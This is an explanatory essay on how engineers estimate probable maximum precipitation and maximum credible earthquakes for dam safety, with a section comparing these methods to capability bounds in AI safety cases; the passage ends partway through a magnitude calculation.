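# Largest credible storms and earthquakes as models for bounding AI capability

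## Why some structures are designed for the largest credible event

The probable maximum precipitation and the maximum credible earthquake are estimates of the worst storm and the worst earthquake that a given place could suffer. Engineers use them to design and check structures whose failure would kill many people, especially large dams and nuclear power plants. They size ordinary works, such as road culverts and city storm drains, for smaller storms that will eventually be exceeded, because the flooding does limited harm and bigger pipes cost more. For a dam above a town, engineers in the United States and many other countries have instead tried to find the largest event that could happen and build for it.

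*Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation*, a 2024 National Academies review written for the federal weather agency, reports that American regulators class 16,564 dams as high-hazard, about 18 percent of the national inventory. A dam is high-hazard if its failure would probably kill people, whatever the dam's condition, so a sound dam can enter the class when someone builds houses downstream. More than four in five of these dams are earth embankments, which fail easily once water runs over the top. Their safety therefore depends heavily on the spillway, the channel that carries flood water safely past the dam, and on how large a flood its designer planned for.

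### Short records and very rare storms

Rainfall records go back about 10 to 100 years, but the storms that matter for a high-hazard dam come far less often. The National Academies estimate that storms as large as present design values have return periods of 10,000 to 10 million years, and they call this range a rough assessment.

The annual exceedance probability (AEP) of a rainfall depth is the chance that any one year brings more than that depth. The return period is its inverse, so an AEP of 1 in 10,000 and a return period of 10,000 years state the same thing. The second name suggests a timetable, and there is none: a 10,000-year storm can come next spring. If the AEP is p, the chance of at least one exceedance in n years is

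1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

provided that the years are independent and that p stays the same from year to year. The constancy of p is one form of the assumption of stationarity, that the process behind past extremes will go on unchanged. For p = 1/10,000 and n = 100 the formula gives 0.00995, or about a 1 percent chance of exceedance in a century.

The same arithmetic shows why records help so little. A gauge that has run without a break for 100 years has only about a 1 percent chance of having recorded a 10,000-year storm. Even if it had, nobody could tell from that record alone whether the storm's return period was 10,000 years or 500.

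Across 16,564 dams, an annual exceedance probability (AEP) of 1 in 10,000 means about 1.7 exceedances a year, even though the risk for a single dam is about 1% in a century, which may sound tolerable. The committee rounds this to two catastrophic failures a year and thinks society would probably not accept it. At the other end of the committee's range, an AEP of 1 in 10 million gives one failure in about 600 years. Both failure rates assume that a dam fails whenever its design storm is exceeded, which is too pessimistic for some dams. The two AEPs differ by a factor of a thousand, and rainfall records cannot settle which is closer to the truth.

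### The 1913 flood and the largest storm

Before 1900, American dam designers often had little information about past floods except high-water marks on the river bank. According to the National Academies' 1985 report *Safety of Dams*, some designed for twice the largest known flood. Many engineers assumed that each river had already had its largest possible flood.

Floods in Ohio's Miami Valley contradicted that belief. The flood of 1884 was far worse than the record flood of 1866, and the flood of March 1913 was much larger than both. Up to 11 inches of rain fell on parts of Ohio in four days, on ground already soaked by a wet winter. More than 600 people died across Ohio, Indiana and other states. The Miami Conservancy District, the public body later set up to protect the valley, counts more than 360 of those deaths in the Miami Valley.

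The city of Dayton hired Arthur Morgan, a hydraulic engineer, who would not choose any flood-control works until he had estimated the largest possible flood. *Taking Engineering by Storm* (The Bent of Tau Beta Pi, 2004) describes how his staff went from house to house marking the high-water level in paint, while others studied past storms across the Midwest. He also sent experts to Europe to read centuries of flood records for the Seine at Paris, the Danube at Vienna and the Tiber at Rome. On those rivers, the largest flood in one or two thousand years seemed to be at most 20 or 25 percent larger than the largest in a century or two, and an excess of 40 percent looked impossible. Morgan therefore designed for 40 percent more runoff than in the 1913 flood, and the Miami Conservancy District still describes its system in those terms.

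This was a great advance on doubling the last flood, but a ratio from the Tiber may not hold for the Miami. The same article points out that the Miami's flow varies more widely between its lowest and highest levels than that of almost any river outside semi-desert country. Morgan had to judge that the ratio did hold, or that his margin would cover the difference. The later history does not settle whether he was right. By 2004 his five dams had held back high water more than 1,500 times, but the worst of those floods only approached the level of 1913, so none had used the extra 40 percent.

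The District's lasting contribution was a catalogue of extreme storms from around the country and a procedure for placing a storm from one region over another, which let Ohio plan for storms that had struck other states. When dam building accelerated in the 1930s, the US Army Corps of Engineers took over the catalogue. In 1937 the Weather Bureau set up a section to determine the limiting rates of rainfall.

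This led to the probable maximum precipitation (PMP), traditionally defined as the greatest depth of rain that is physically possible for a given duration, storm area, place and time of year. A region therefore has many PMPs, and the value for six hours of rain over ten square miles differs from the value for three days over ten thousand. In practice, the PMP is the result of a fixed procedure. The World Meteorological Organization acknowledged this in its 1973 manual by adding an "operational definition", which consists of the steps hydrometeorologists follow to reach the answers they give to engineers. Engineers use the PMP to compute the probable maximum flood (PMF), the flood that would result if that rain fell on the river basin in unfavourable conditions, such as on soaked ground or melting snow. The spillway must be able to pass this flood.

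The word "probable" in "probable maximum precipitation" has misled many readers, because the estimate has no probability assigned to it. Early reports used the term "maximum possible" precipitation. The Weather Bureau changed the name in the 1950s because its staff knew how uncertain their estimates were. According to the National Academies' history of the term, the Bureau did not intend to change the values.

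Engineers wanted a maximum partly because estimating frequencies had worked badly. From about 1930, some fitted statistical curves to flood records and extended them to rare floods, but floods then arrived that were far larger than the curves had allowed for. American designers largely gave up the method for rare events, although British guidance went on to specify a 10,000-year flood for some dams. A maximum also spared designers from having to say how often a failure is acceptable, which may require saying what a life is worth. In 1973 a committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers proposed putting a value on lives when choosing spillways for existing dams. Designers would price deaths at what the courts awarded, add the expected damages to the cost of the spillway, and choose the spillway with the lowest total. The proposal did not catch on. Engineers disliked putting a price on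 lives and having a dam's safety depend on the interest rate in the year of its design.

If nothing larger can occur, these questions go away, which is a strong reason to use this standard. It also has a good record. The National Academies note that floods beyond the design criteria have very rarely destroyed high-hazard structures. That record is weaker evidence for the estimates than it sounds, because a flood large enough to show that an estimate was somewhat too low might not occur at any one site for centuries.

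### The largest earthquake

Dam engineers arrived at the idea of a largest earthquake differently. From about 1930 to 1970 they represented an earthquake as a steady sideways push on the dam, usually between 5 and 15 percent of its weight. They had some reason for confidence, since none of the fourteen earth dams within five miles of the fault that broke in the 1906 San Francisco earthquake suffered significant damage. Then in 1971 the San Fernando earthquake nearly destroyed the Lower Van Norman Dam in California, which engineers had judged safe by this method. By that time computers could simulate how a dam responds to shaking from moment to moment, but someone had to choose which earthquake to simulate.

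Most American agencies chose the maximum credible earthquake (MCE), the largest earthquake that experts reasonably believe a known fault or source zone could produce. Engineers also use the term loosely for the shaking that such an earthquake would cause at the dam. They accept damage to the dam in an MCE as long as the damage does not release the reservoir.

"Credible" is a weaker standard than "possible". The National Academies reported in 1985 that the Bureau of Reclamation, a large federal dam builder, asked for "a rational and believable event" that fits all known geological facts, and that the Corps of Engineers tied its definition to what geologists currently know of the region. Practitioners also kept a "reasonable" return period in mind, and nobody took the MCE to be an earthquake that would not be exceeded for 100 million years. The MCE is therefore defined by what informed people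 currently believe could happen, whereas the PMP is defined as a limit in nature. The estimates used in practice differ less than the definitions because they draw on similar materials.

### What goes into such an estimate

In a 1939 report, the Weather Bureau said its staff would treat all the available data exhaustively and extrapolate to physical upper limits, using the "composite judgment" of the technical group. Every estimate of a largest storm or earthquake since then has likewise combined a physical limiting argument, a record of extremes, and expert judgment.

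A physical limiting argument uses a law or a measured constraint to find a value that a quantity cannot exceed. Rain requires water vapour, and a column of air at a given temperature can hold only a limited amount. An earthquake releases strain along a fault, and great earthquakes need long faults. Engineers also use the record, which is the storm catalogue for rain, and past earthquakes and mapped faults for shaking. They must judge which distant storms could have fallen on the basin, or how long a return period is still reasonable.

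Physics supplies only part of an estimate of the largest credible flood. Robert Horton, the leading American hydrologist of the early twentieth century, argued that a small stream cannot produce a great Mississippi flood for much the same reason that a barnyard hen cannot lay an egg a yard across. This argument only makes it plausible that some limit exists, and a spillway designer needs to know whether the limit for a particular stream is twice the largest recorded flood or ten times. The designer cannot find that limit by simply setting every physical factor to its highest value. In a 1966 report on the Pacific Northwest, the Weather Bureau observed that combining unlimited transposition with the maximum of wind, moisture and every other factor gives unrealistic results. Its staff instead combined near-maximum values of one factor with merely high values of others, and had to judge at several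 steps how far to go.

Physics alone therefore tends to give a bound that is too loose to use, so a usable bound also rests partly on judgment and a short record. For rain, the 2024 committee found no compelling case for an upper limit, even a loose one, and recommended redefining the PMP as a depth with a very small probability of being exceeded.

### The corresponding question about AI

No published work appears to apply these engineers' procedures to AI in detail, so the comparison has to be judged on its own merits. It is worth attempting because people who build or regulate AI systems sometimes need to defend the same kind of claim.

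A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It can include an inability argument, which is an argument that the system could not do a particular harm, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network without expert help, even if someone wanted it to. This is attractive for the same reason as designing for a maximum flood, because if the system cannot do the harm at all, nobody has to estimate how often its safeguards would fail.

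An inability argument depends on a capability bound, which is a level of performance that the developer claims the system does not exceed under stated conditions. These conditions are part of the bound, just as duration and area are part of a probable maximum precipitation (PMP) estimate. They include the tools and computation the system can use on a task, and the effort people have put into drawing out its best performance (elicitation).

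A best guess of the system's ability cannot serve as the bound. If the developer's median estimate lies just below the dangerous level, the developer believes there is an even chance that the true ability is higher, perhaps high enough to do the harm. Similarly, if a dam engineer sized a spillway for the median estimate of the coming century's largest flood, it would have an even chance of proving too small within a hundred years. Underestimating is also worse than overestimating, because it can kill people rather than waste concrete or keep a harmless system under restrictions.

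Testing alone cannot establish that a system is unable to do a task. A success shows that the system can do it, but a failure shows only that it failed with those instructions, those tools and that many tries. Test results give a lower bound on capability, while an inability argument needs an upper bound. More tests of the same kind help only slowly. If a system fails all 100 independent attempts, a true success rate of almost 3 percent is still compatible with that result at the usual 95 percent confidence level, since 0.97 to the power of 100 is about 0.05. At that rate, someone who made ten thousand attempts would expect close to 300 successes. Even this figure covers only attempts made in the same way as the tests, not attempts by a user who finds a better way to instruct the system.

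Someone testing an AI system is in much the same position as someone with a hundred years of rain gauge readings. To the extent that dam engineers got beyond their readings, they did so by using physical constraints that don't depend on the record of past disasters, such as the moisture available to a storm or the length of a fault. What comparable constraint could bound AI capability?

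## Estimating the probable maximum precipitation

The air above a river basin can hold only a limited amount of water vapour, which gives the probable maximum precipitation (PMP) much of its credibility. But moisture is one of four quantities that determine how much rain a storm drops, and the hydrometeorologists who estimate PMP have to account for the other three differently. Anyone looking for a comparable limit on AI should first know how much of a rainfall estimate depends on this one.

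The World Meteorological Organization's *Manual on Estimation of Probable Maximum Precipitation* (2009) sets out the usual sequence. Analysts start with the greatest storms on record, scale each one up to the most moisture it could have had, move it to the region they are designing for, draw a smooth curve over all the results, and compute the flood that the rain would produce. In hilly country they also correct for terrain. Scaling and moving are both multiplications, so their order does not affect the answer.

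### The storm catalogue

For each storm, the catalogue tabulates the greatest average depth of rain over areas of various sizes and for various durations. These depths are measured, but often only roughly, because the most violent storms are small and usually miss the official rain gauges. Investigators therefore carry out what engineers call a bucket survey, in which they visit the area after the storm and look for anything that stood outside and filled with water. They divide the volume of water in each container by the area of its opening to get the depth of rain.

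The most important American example comes from Smethport, Pennsylvania, where 780 mm of rain fell in four and a half hours on 18 and 19 July 1942. The area had no standard gauge. According to the National Academies, investigators collected more than 400 readings from containers, and the record figure came from a mason jar. Another world record, 560 mm in two and three-quarter hours at D'Hanis, Texas, in 1935, came from a cattle trough. Surveyors also measured the floods that followed, which makes such readings more trustworthy than they would be from the containers alone. At Smethport, the river flows and hillside debris flows were both as extreme as the rain.

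The catalogue's weakness is that storms were more likely to enter it if they did harm. The US Geological Survey studied the D'Hanis storm closely because people had died, and the Smethport storm because it had wrecked railway lines. A storm of the same size over empty country might have gone unrecorded, and the Survey's list of extreme floods includes many for which nobody measured the rain. Funding for such studies also shrank as federal dam building ended in the early 1980s. Weather radar has since filled some of the gap. A storm that radar observed over Rapidan, Virginia, in June 1995 now sets the PMP for durations under six hours across much of the central Appalachians.

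The National Academies conclude that this uneven coverage rules out an ordinary margin of error. Calculating one requires knowing how the sample was drawn and how many observations it represents, and neither is clear for the storm catalogue.

### Moving a storm

The rainfall record at any one place is short, but the combined record of many places with a similar climate is much longer. Storm transposition uses this combined record by treating a storm that struck one place as if it could strike another. It often raises the estimate more than any other step. The hydrometeorologist Gilman called it the greatest maximizing process for a given basin in a 1964 handbook chapter that the National Academies reprint in part. He wrote that the PMP is only slightly above the largest recorded rainfall in some basins and several times as large in others.

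The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Storm transposition* describes the technique as a way to establish "a definite lower bound" for the PMP. If 780 mm fell at Smethport, and another valley differs from Smethport in no way that matters to a storm, then 780 mm can fall in that valley, and the maximum there is at least that high. The argument needs no theory of limits, but someone must decide which differences matter. The glossary entry leaves this judgment open, referring only to where the storm "may reasonably be expected to occur".

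Arthur Morgan's staff had to make this decision for the Miami Valley. In July 1916 a storm on the eastern edge of the Blue Ridge Mountains in North Carolina brought far more rain than any other storm in their catalogue. They left it out because they judged that such storms could not cross the mountains. Federal meteorologists later reasoned similarly about the Smethport storm. They mapped a region where it could have occurred, about 1,000 miles long, from northern Alabama to central New York, and set the eastern boundary near the western crest of the Appalachians. The National Academies committee finds the boundary plausible but knows of no compelling scientific argument for it.

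Over large parts of the eastern United States, the PMP for durations of less than a day depends strongly on whether the site lies inside the region where the Smethport storm is considered possible. Several recent state studies arrived at values 20 to 60 percent below the 1978 federal estimates in Hydrometeorological Report 51, so a dam owner might now design for 200 to 400 mm where the federal value was 500 mm. According to the National Academies, the new values are lower largely because the consultants who made them put tighter limits on where a few crucial storms could occur, especially the Smethport storm.

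Analysts also use a storm's type to decide where else it could occur, and classifying a storm takes judgment. The remnants of Hurricane Ida, which brought PMP-scale rainfall to the northeastern states in 2021, could be classified as a tropical, extratropical or local storm, and the choice would change the PMP in the places to which analysts might move it.

Weather models may eventually do part of this work. Mure-Ravaud (2026), in *On Using Medium-Range Ensemble Forecasts for Storm Transposition of Synoptic-Scale Systems*, studied a cluster of atmospheric rivers, long narrow streams of water vapour, that reached the American West Coast in October 2021. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts routinely runs 51 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, which drift far apart over a week or two. If one forecast brings the storm to the basin of interest, the storm could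 have gone there, at least according to the model's physics. Mure-Ravaud chose the wettest such forecast for each of two basins farther north, shifted the model's starting fields slightly to place the storm better, and obtained 24-hour precipitation depths of 119 mm for the Willamette basin and 98 mm for the Nass.

This is a better reason for moving a storm than a meteorologist's sense of what is plausible. It still doesn't set a firm boundary, because the region the storm can reach grows as more forecasts are added. The method also has no rule for how large the final shift may be, and Mure-Ravaud expects engineers to keep deciding that case by case.

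### Scaling up the moisture

The physical part of the method starts from an approximate equation for heavy rain. The National Academies take it from a 1996 paper by Doswell and colleagues, who built on ideas that the Weather Bureau had used in the 1940s:

P = E × q × w × D

P is the depth of rain at a point, and E is the precipitation efficiency, roughly the share of rising water vapour that reaches the ground as rain. The variable q is the moisture content of the air entering the storm, w is the average speed at which that air rises, and D is how long the rain lasts.

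Ideally, one would calculate the largest possible P from the largest possible value of each factor. The designer chooses D. In the heaviest storms E is close to 1, and it can briefly exceed 1 when winds carry in raindrops that formed elsewhere. Weather stations have recorded humidity for long enough to show roughly how high q can go. The largest w is harder to determine. Nobody could measure how fast air rose inside a great storm when the Weather Bureau devised the method, and this is still very hard to do in violent thunderstorms.

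The Bureau's meteorologists got round this by dividing both sides of the equation by q:

E × w × D = P / q

They could estimate both quantities on the right for a recorded storm. The rain that a storm produced per unit of moisture therefore shows how strong its updraft and efficiency were in combination, even though nobody observed either. Now suppose that one storm in the catalogue had the largest value of E × w × D that can occur for its duration. Suppose also that the storm would have worked just as hard in moister air. The greatest possible rainfall is then that storm's value of P / q multiplied by the greatest possible moisture:

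PMP = P(observed) × q(maximum) / q(observed)

So far, the method has used physics only to set an upper limit on q. It relies on the catalogue of recorded storms for the strength of the storm. In his 1967 explanation of the procedure, the government hydrometeorologist Myers wrote that the sample must be large enough for the winds of at least one storm to have come "very near the maximum that nature can be expected to produce" in the region. The National Weather Service repeated this assumption in its 1994 report on the Pacific Northwest, explaining that it was necessary because not all of the physics of extreme rainfall is known.

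That explains why the meteorologists needed the assumption, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true. The catalogue can't provide that evidence either, because it would look the same whether or not it contained the strongest possible storm. The case for the assumption rests on transposition, because the more storms an analyst can legitimately transpose to a site, the more likely it is that one of them came close to the limit, if there is one.

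In practice analysts replace q with precipitable water, the depth of liquid that would result if all the vapour in a column of air condensed. Suppose a storm dropped 300 mm of rain from air with 50 mm of precipitable water, and that the most ever expected at that place and season is 65 mm. The moisture factor is 65/50, or 1.3, and the maximized storm is

300 × 65/50 = 390 mm

If the analyst then moves the storm to a site where the maximum is only 58 mm, it shrinks in proportion:

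390 × 58/65 = 348 mm

The 65 cancels out, leaving 300 × 58/50, so the adjustment depends only on how moist the storm was and how moist the air at the new site can become.

Analysts have to estimate both numbers. Nobody measured the vapour above most old storms, so analysts infer it from the dew point at the ground, the temperature at which the air's vapour starts to condense. They must reconstruct the storm's path, pick weather stations upwind of it, and decide which air reached the storm just before the rain began. Storms near a coast may have no station upwind, in which case analysts use the temperature of the sea surface instead. The National Academies report that different analysts can arrive at different dew points for the same storm, and that the results are hard to reproduce. Small differences affect the final estimate. If a second analyst put the storm's moisture at 45 mm instead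 of 50, the transposed storm in the example would be 387 mm.

The maximum moisture is also less of a limit than its name suggests. Analysts commonly use the dew point with a return period of only 100 years. Because the storm might have come at a moister time of year, they take the value for a date up to two weeks closer to summer, so a storm of 16 April gets the maximum for 30 April. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis (2006), in *A probabilistic approach to the concept of Probable Maximum Precipitation*, object that the method treats a value from historical dew-point records as an upper limit. Physics fixes how much vapour air can hold at a given temperature, but analysts rely on weather records and a convention to set how warm and moist the air over a basin can get.

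### The cap on the moisture factor

Analysts usually cap the moisture factor at 1.5. If the storm in the example had held only 40 mm of moisture, the formula would give a factor of 1.625 and a maximized depth of 488 mm, and the cap would reduce the depth to 450 mm.

The cap of 1.5 is meant to avoid over-adjustment, which is a reasonable concern because a storm that formed in fairly dry air might have developed quite differently with 50% more moisture. But the National Academies committee found no clear justification for the value 1.5. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* compared PMP estimates with 3,000-year rainfall from a large set of climate simulations and found that the usual method gave values that were too high in places with low surface dew points. Capping the adjustment factor at 2.0 brought the estimates closer to the simulated values. For a storm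 whose uncapped factor is 2 or more, a cap of 2.0 gives an estimate a third higher than a cap of 1.5 does.

The cap is hard to reconcile with the derivation. If rain rose in proportion to moisture while everything else stayed fixed, a factor of 1.8 would be as sound as a factor of 1.2. By using a cap, practitioners concede that the proportionality holds only near the conditions in which the storm occurred, and they set that limit by custom.

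### Does extra moisture change the storm?

The formula also assumes that a storm's winds do not depend on its moisture. But water vapour releases heat when it condenses, and the heat makes the air more buoyant, so moister air can rise faster. An increase in q may therefore also increase w.

In one of the catalogue's own storms, which dropped 305 mm of rain on Holt, Missouri, in 42 minutes in June 1947, observers saw that surges in strength coincided with increases in the moisture flowing into the storm. Researchers simulating intense storms have generally found that rainfall does not change in proportion to moisture. Records of hourly extremes also suggest that rainfall increases more than proportionally. Air can hold about 7 percent more vapour per degree Celsius of warming, while modelling studies put the rise in extreme hourly rainfall at 10 to 14 percent per degree. According to the National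 Academies' summary of recent research, one-hour extremes increase 1.5 to 2 times as much as moisture does.

For the example storm, the moisture factor of 1.3 means 30 percent more moisture. If 300 mm had fallen in a single hour, and if the research result held over so large a change, the rain would increase by 45 to 60 percent, to between 435 and 480 mm. The standard formula gives 390 mm, so the estimate that engineers present as a maximum would be 10 to 19 percent too low, even if the catalogue had no gaps.

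The committee thinks the assumption may hold approximately for rain that lasts a day or more. This helps the owners of dams on large rivers, where long storms matter most. But many high-hazard dams and nuclear plants are in small watersheds, where short bursts of rain cause the damage.

Extra moisture can also reduce the rain at a given spot. The worst thunderstorms stay in one place only when rain evaporating beneath them produces the right amount of cold air. A little more or less moisture can set the storm moving and spread its rain over a wider area. Mure-Ravaud cites simulations by Toride and colleagues in which saturating the air at the edges of the model did not always give the most rain over the target basin. Assuming independence can therefore make an estimate too high or too low. For short storms it seems to make estimates too low on average, but an analyst would have to simulate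 a particular storm to know the direction of the error.

### Mountains and barriers

Analysts also correct for terrain. If a ridge stands between a site and its moisture source, they assume that only the vapour above the height of the ridge gets across. They multiply the storm's rainfall by a barrier factor, which is the precipitable water above the ridge divided by the precipitable water above the site. In the example, if 8 of the 58 mm lie below the top of a ridge, the factor is 50/58. This reduces the storm's rainfall from 348 mm to 300 mm, which happens to be the amount the original storm dropped.

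The humidity figures behind this factor are estimates of the kind already described. The analyst also has to represent a mountain range by a single average height and assume that the vapour stays in fixed layers while the air crosses it. The National Academies committee considers such fixed layering unlikely in real weather. The factor also doesn't account for any ridge that reduced the storm's moisture in its original location.

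Mountains can also increase rain by forcing moist air upwards, and the committee has the least confidence in the correction for this effect. The Weather Service separated the rain a storm would have produced over flat ground from the rain the slopes added, moved only the flat-ground part to the new site, and then accounted for the slopes there. The steps are complicated and poorly documented, other analysts find the results hard to replicate, and recent studies have dropped the method.

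Most analysts now use a shortcut to adjust a storm's rainfall for a new location. They look up the 100-year rainfall at both places on a federal map and multiply the storm's rainfall by the ratio of the new location's value to the original's. If the 100-year depth is 150 mm at the original location and 180 mm at the new one, they increase the storm's rainfall by 20 percent.

But two places can differ in their 100-year rainfall for reasons unrelated to hills. One may have moister air, which the analyst may have already corrected for, or fewer gauges. Nobody has shown that the 100-year ratio also applies to the rarest storms. For durations under a day, the upper Ohio Valley is a low point on the map of 100-year rainfall but a high point on the map of PMP. The shortcut also brings rainfall frequencies into a procedure whose users wanted to avoid them.

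### Drawing the envelope

For each duration and area, the largest of the site's adjusted storms gives a minimum value for the PMP. These values can be uneven. For example, the catalogue may contain very large six-hour and 24-hour storms but nothing remarkable at 12 hours, although no one doubts that a great 12-hour storm is possible. The analyst therefore draws a smooth curve on or above all the points, first across durations and then across areas, and finally smooths the values across the map so that they are consistent between neighbouring places.

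This step, called envelopment, compensates for having few storms. It can raise the estimate above the adjusted storms but cannot lower it. However, the analyst chooses the shape of the curve between the points, and the committee finds little basis for that choice in physics or statistics.

Omitting smoothing also causes problems. Since about 2013, many state studies have divided the map into fixed zones without smoothing across their borders, so the PMP jumps at the borders in parts of Virginia, Texas, Colorado and New Mexico. These studies also omitted smoothing across durations and areas, which lowered the estimates in some locations.

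### How many extremes to combine

In 1939 the Weather Bureau described its aim as finding the storm that "cannot under any combination of meteorological factors be exceeded". Read literally, this would require analysts to combine the worst value of every factor. Hydrometeorological Report 43, the Bureau's 1966 study of the Pacific Northwest, rejected that approach as unrealistic. In the same passage, which the National Academies quote, the report called the decision of which storms to maximize, and how much, "all-important to the upper limit".

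Later reports kept to this policy. The Weather Service's 1999 report on California explains that analysts maximize moisture but let other factors act "in a lesser manner", so that extremes do not combine unreasonably. This is sensible engineering, since a spillway built for every extreme at once might be very expensive and protect against a storm that the atmosphere cannot produce. But a depth calculated from one maximum and several high values is not the greatest depth that those factors allow. It relies on a judgment that the factors are unlikely to all be worse together, although the procedure assigns no probability to that combination.

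The WMO states that no method exists for quantifying the accuracy of a PMP, and warns that an estimate given to the nearest millimetre is not accurate to the nearest millimetre. It recommends checking an estimate against others and against the largest rainfall recorded nearby. Some researchers have also asked experts for a range of values for each uncertain input and recomputed the PMP many times. This shows which judgments affect the estimate most, but the National Academies point out that if every expert agreed about every storm, the computed range would shrink to zero even though the catalogue of storms would be just as short.

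### From rain to flood

A spillway has to pass a flow of water, so the last step is to convert the PMP into the probable maximum flood (PMF). Analysts first spread the rain over the catchment. In the Australian method for short storms, which the WMO describes, they lay a set of nested ellipses over a map and shift and rotate them until the smallest possible ellipse encloses the catchment. They then give each ring its own depth of rain, with the most in the middle. Hydrologists decide in what order the heavy and light hours of rain arrive, how wet the ground is and how much water the river already carries, then compute the flow into the reservoir hour by hour.

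Hydrologists can measure the area of the basin and check their model of the river against past floods, although none of those was as large as the probable maximum flood (PMF). They must choose what to assume about the state of the ground and the order of the rainfall. The kind of storm that matters also depends on the basin, since thunderstorms usually produce the worst rain over small areas for a few hours and large weather systems produce it over big basins for days.

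The WMO's manual treats it as an assumption that the greatest rainfall causes the greatest flood. This assumption can fail where snow is deep, because a smaller rainstorm that melts the snow may endanger a dam more than a larger one on dry ground. Such places may need a separate estimate of probable maximum precipitation (PMP) for each season.

### Hershfield's statistical method

In many countries there are too few well-studied storms for this procedure. Hershfield offered a much simpler one in *Estimating the Probable Maximum Precipitation* (1961). It needs only the largest rainfall of each year at a gauge, usually over 24 hours:

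PMP = mean + K × standard deviation

Here K is the number of standard deviations by which the most extreme rainfall exceeds the average annual maximum. To find it, Hershfield used about 95,000 station-years of data from 2,645 gauges, about 90 percent of them in the United States. For each gauge, he computed how many standard deviations the largest annual maximum on record lay above the mean of the other annual maxima. He left the largest value out of the mean and the standard deviation because one enormous storm would inflate both and so look less exceptional than it was. The highest K at any gauge was 15.

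For a gauge where the annual maximum averages 80 mm with a standard deviation of 30 mm, the method gives 80 + 15 × 30, or 530 mm. Hershfield later decided that 15 was too high for rainy regions and for durations under 24 hours, and too low for dry regions. He replaced it with a chart on which the multiplier, K, runs from 5 to 20. Those two values would give 230 and 680 mm at the example gauge.

The formula has no terms for moisture, wind or terrain, but it has much in common with the longer procedure. The WMO notes that it too is a kind of transposition, in which analysts move an abstract number, K, from one place to another instead of a particular storm. It also uses the worst case on record as a guide to the worst case possible. If both methods measured a natural limit, their estimates ought to agree, but sometimes they don't. Hershfield reported in his 1961 paper that either method could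 give the higher estimate, occasionally by more than a factor of two.

Hershfield's data are also far better suited to statistical analysis than the storm catalogue, because every gauge contributes one value a year, even without a major storm. Koutsoyiannis (1999), in *A probabilistic view of Hershfield's method for estimating probable maximum precipitation*, used them to test whether 15 was an upper limit on K. If it were, K should level off in increasingly rare cases, but it climbed faster. Koutsoyiannis concluded that 15 was the largest value in a finite sample, and that Hershfield would have found a larger one with more gauges. The WMO's own 1986 manual mentions values of 25 to 30 from the United States and Canada. At the example gauge, a K of 25 would mean 830 mm.

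Koutsoyiannis then fitted a generalized extreme value distribution, a family of curves that statisticians use for annual maxima. Its shape parameter determines whether the curve has an upper limit, and the fitted value of 0.13 means, in his notation, that it has none. On this curve, the chance that a year's largest rainfall stays below K = 15 is 0.999982, or a return period of about 55,700 years. A slightly different fit gave 58,600 years, and he rounded the result to 60,000.

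The 60,000-year figure is less precise than it looks, because Koutsoyiannis had to treat thousands of gauges in different climates as samples from a single population. It describes an average gauge and could be well off for a particular one. He replies that Hershfield pooled the same gauges in the same way when he took one value of K from all of them. A simple count of one case of K = 15 in 95,000 station-years would give a return period of 95,000 years. The two estimates are close enough to suggest that the order of magnitude does not depend much on the choice of curve.

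He also showed that the curve can replace Hershfield's chart if its shape varies with the average annual maximum at the site and the designer uses the 60,000-year rainfall. The depths are about the same, and the designer now knows roughly how often to expect something larger. At a single gauge, the chance of rainfall exceeding the estimate is about 1 in 600 over a century. If all 16,564 of America's high-hazard dams relied on such estimates, rain would exceed the estimate at one of them every three or four years on average.

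## Estimating the maximum credible earthquake

An earthquake happens when the rock on one side of a fault suddenly slips past the rock on the other. A short fault cannot produce a great earthquake, so analysts can set an upper limit on an earthquake's size from the length of the fault, which geologists can map and measure. Hydrometeorologists set the upper limit on a storm's strength less directly, because they have to infer it from the catalogue of past storms. But a dam has to withstand the shaking at its own site, and the length of a fault puts no comparable limit on that shaking.

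The standard procedure for finding the maximum credible earthquake (MCE) is deterministic seismic hazard analysis. Analysts identify the faults near the dam, judge how much of each could break at once, and convert the size of that break to a magnitude. They assume the earthquake occurs at the fault's closest point to the dam, predict the shaking, and design for whichever fault gives the worst result. In principle they don't need to know how often such an earthquake occurs, but most check anyway.

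### Deciding which faults count

Under the guidelines in FEMA's *Earthquake Analyses and Design of Dams* (2005), geologists study the region within at least 100 km of a dam. They map the faults, dig trenches across them and try to date the last movement. For a high-hazard dam, they generally count a fault as active if it has moved in the last 35,000 to 100,000 years. For lower-hazard dams, they may consider only faults that have moved in the Holocene, roughly the last 11,700 years.

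The analysis excludes any fault that last broke before the window began. If a fault breaks every 150,000 years and last broke 120,000 years ago, the analyst treats it as unable to break.

Geologists can also disagree about whether a particular fault is active. In *Seismic Hazard Assessment for Çetin Dam*, Yıldız and Güner describe the analysis for a planned dam in south-eastern Turkey. The national fault map marks the Southeast Anatolian Fault Zone as probably active, but the geologist who surveyed the area judged the stretch near the dam inactive. The Damlı-Beşan Fault determined the MCE instead. It comes within 12.5 km of the dam and has an estimated maximum magnitude of 6.8.

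In some regions, earthquakes cannot be matched to mapped faults. The National Academies reported in 1985 that this was true, with few exceptions, of the United States east of the Rocky Mountains, where the fault breaks do not reach the surface. Analysts there divide the map into provinces with similar geology and estimate one maximum for each. The largest earthquakes usually recur at longer intervals than the historical record covers, so the estimate has to exceed the largest earthquake on record. Yıldız and Güner added 0.5 to the largest recorded magnitude for most of the wider source areas around Çetin, which multiplies the energy by between five and six. Arthur Morgan likewise added a margin of 40 percent to the flood of 1913.

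If the dam lies inside such a province, the closest possible earthquake is directly underneath it. The 1985 report called the resulting shaking unrealistically large, because the biggest earthquake in a province hundreds of kilometres wide is very unlikely to strike exactly there. Analysts therefore assumed some distance between the dam and the earthquake, short enough that a closer earthquake seemed sufficiently improbable. Choosing that distance requires a judgment about probability, which the method is supposed to avoid.

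### From the size of the break to a magnitude

Seismologists measure the size of an earthquake by its seismic moment:

M₀ = μ × A × D

Here μ is the rigidity of the rock, A is the area of fault that slips, and D is the average distance it slips. The US Geological Survey (USGS) converts the moment to a magnitude with a formula that appears in USGS's *Earthquake Magnitude, Energy Release, and Shaking Intensity*:

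M = ⅔ × (log₁₀ M₀ − 9.1)

with M₀ in newton-metres. One whole step of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy. Older scales used the height of the recorded waves, and according to USGS's *Magnitude Types* two of them tend to level off at about 6.5 and 8.3, however large the earthquake. That ceiling came from the way of measuring and had nothing to do with what faults can do.

Suppose that a segment of a fault is 60 km long, reaches 15 km down, and slips 2 m. With a rigidity of 30 billion pascals, a common value for the earth's crust, the moment is

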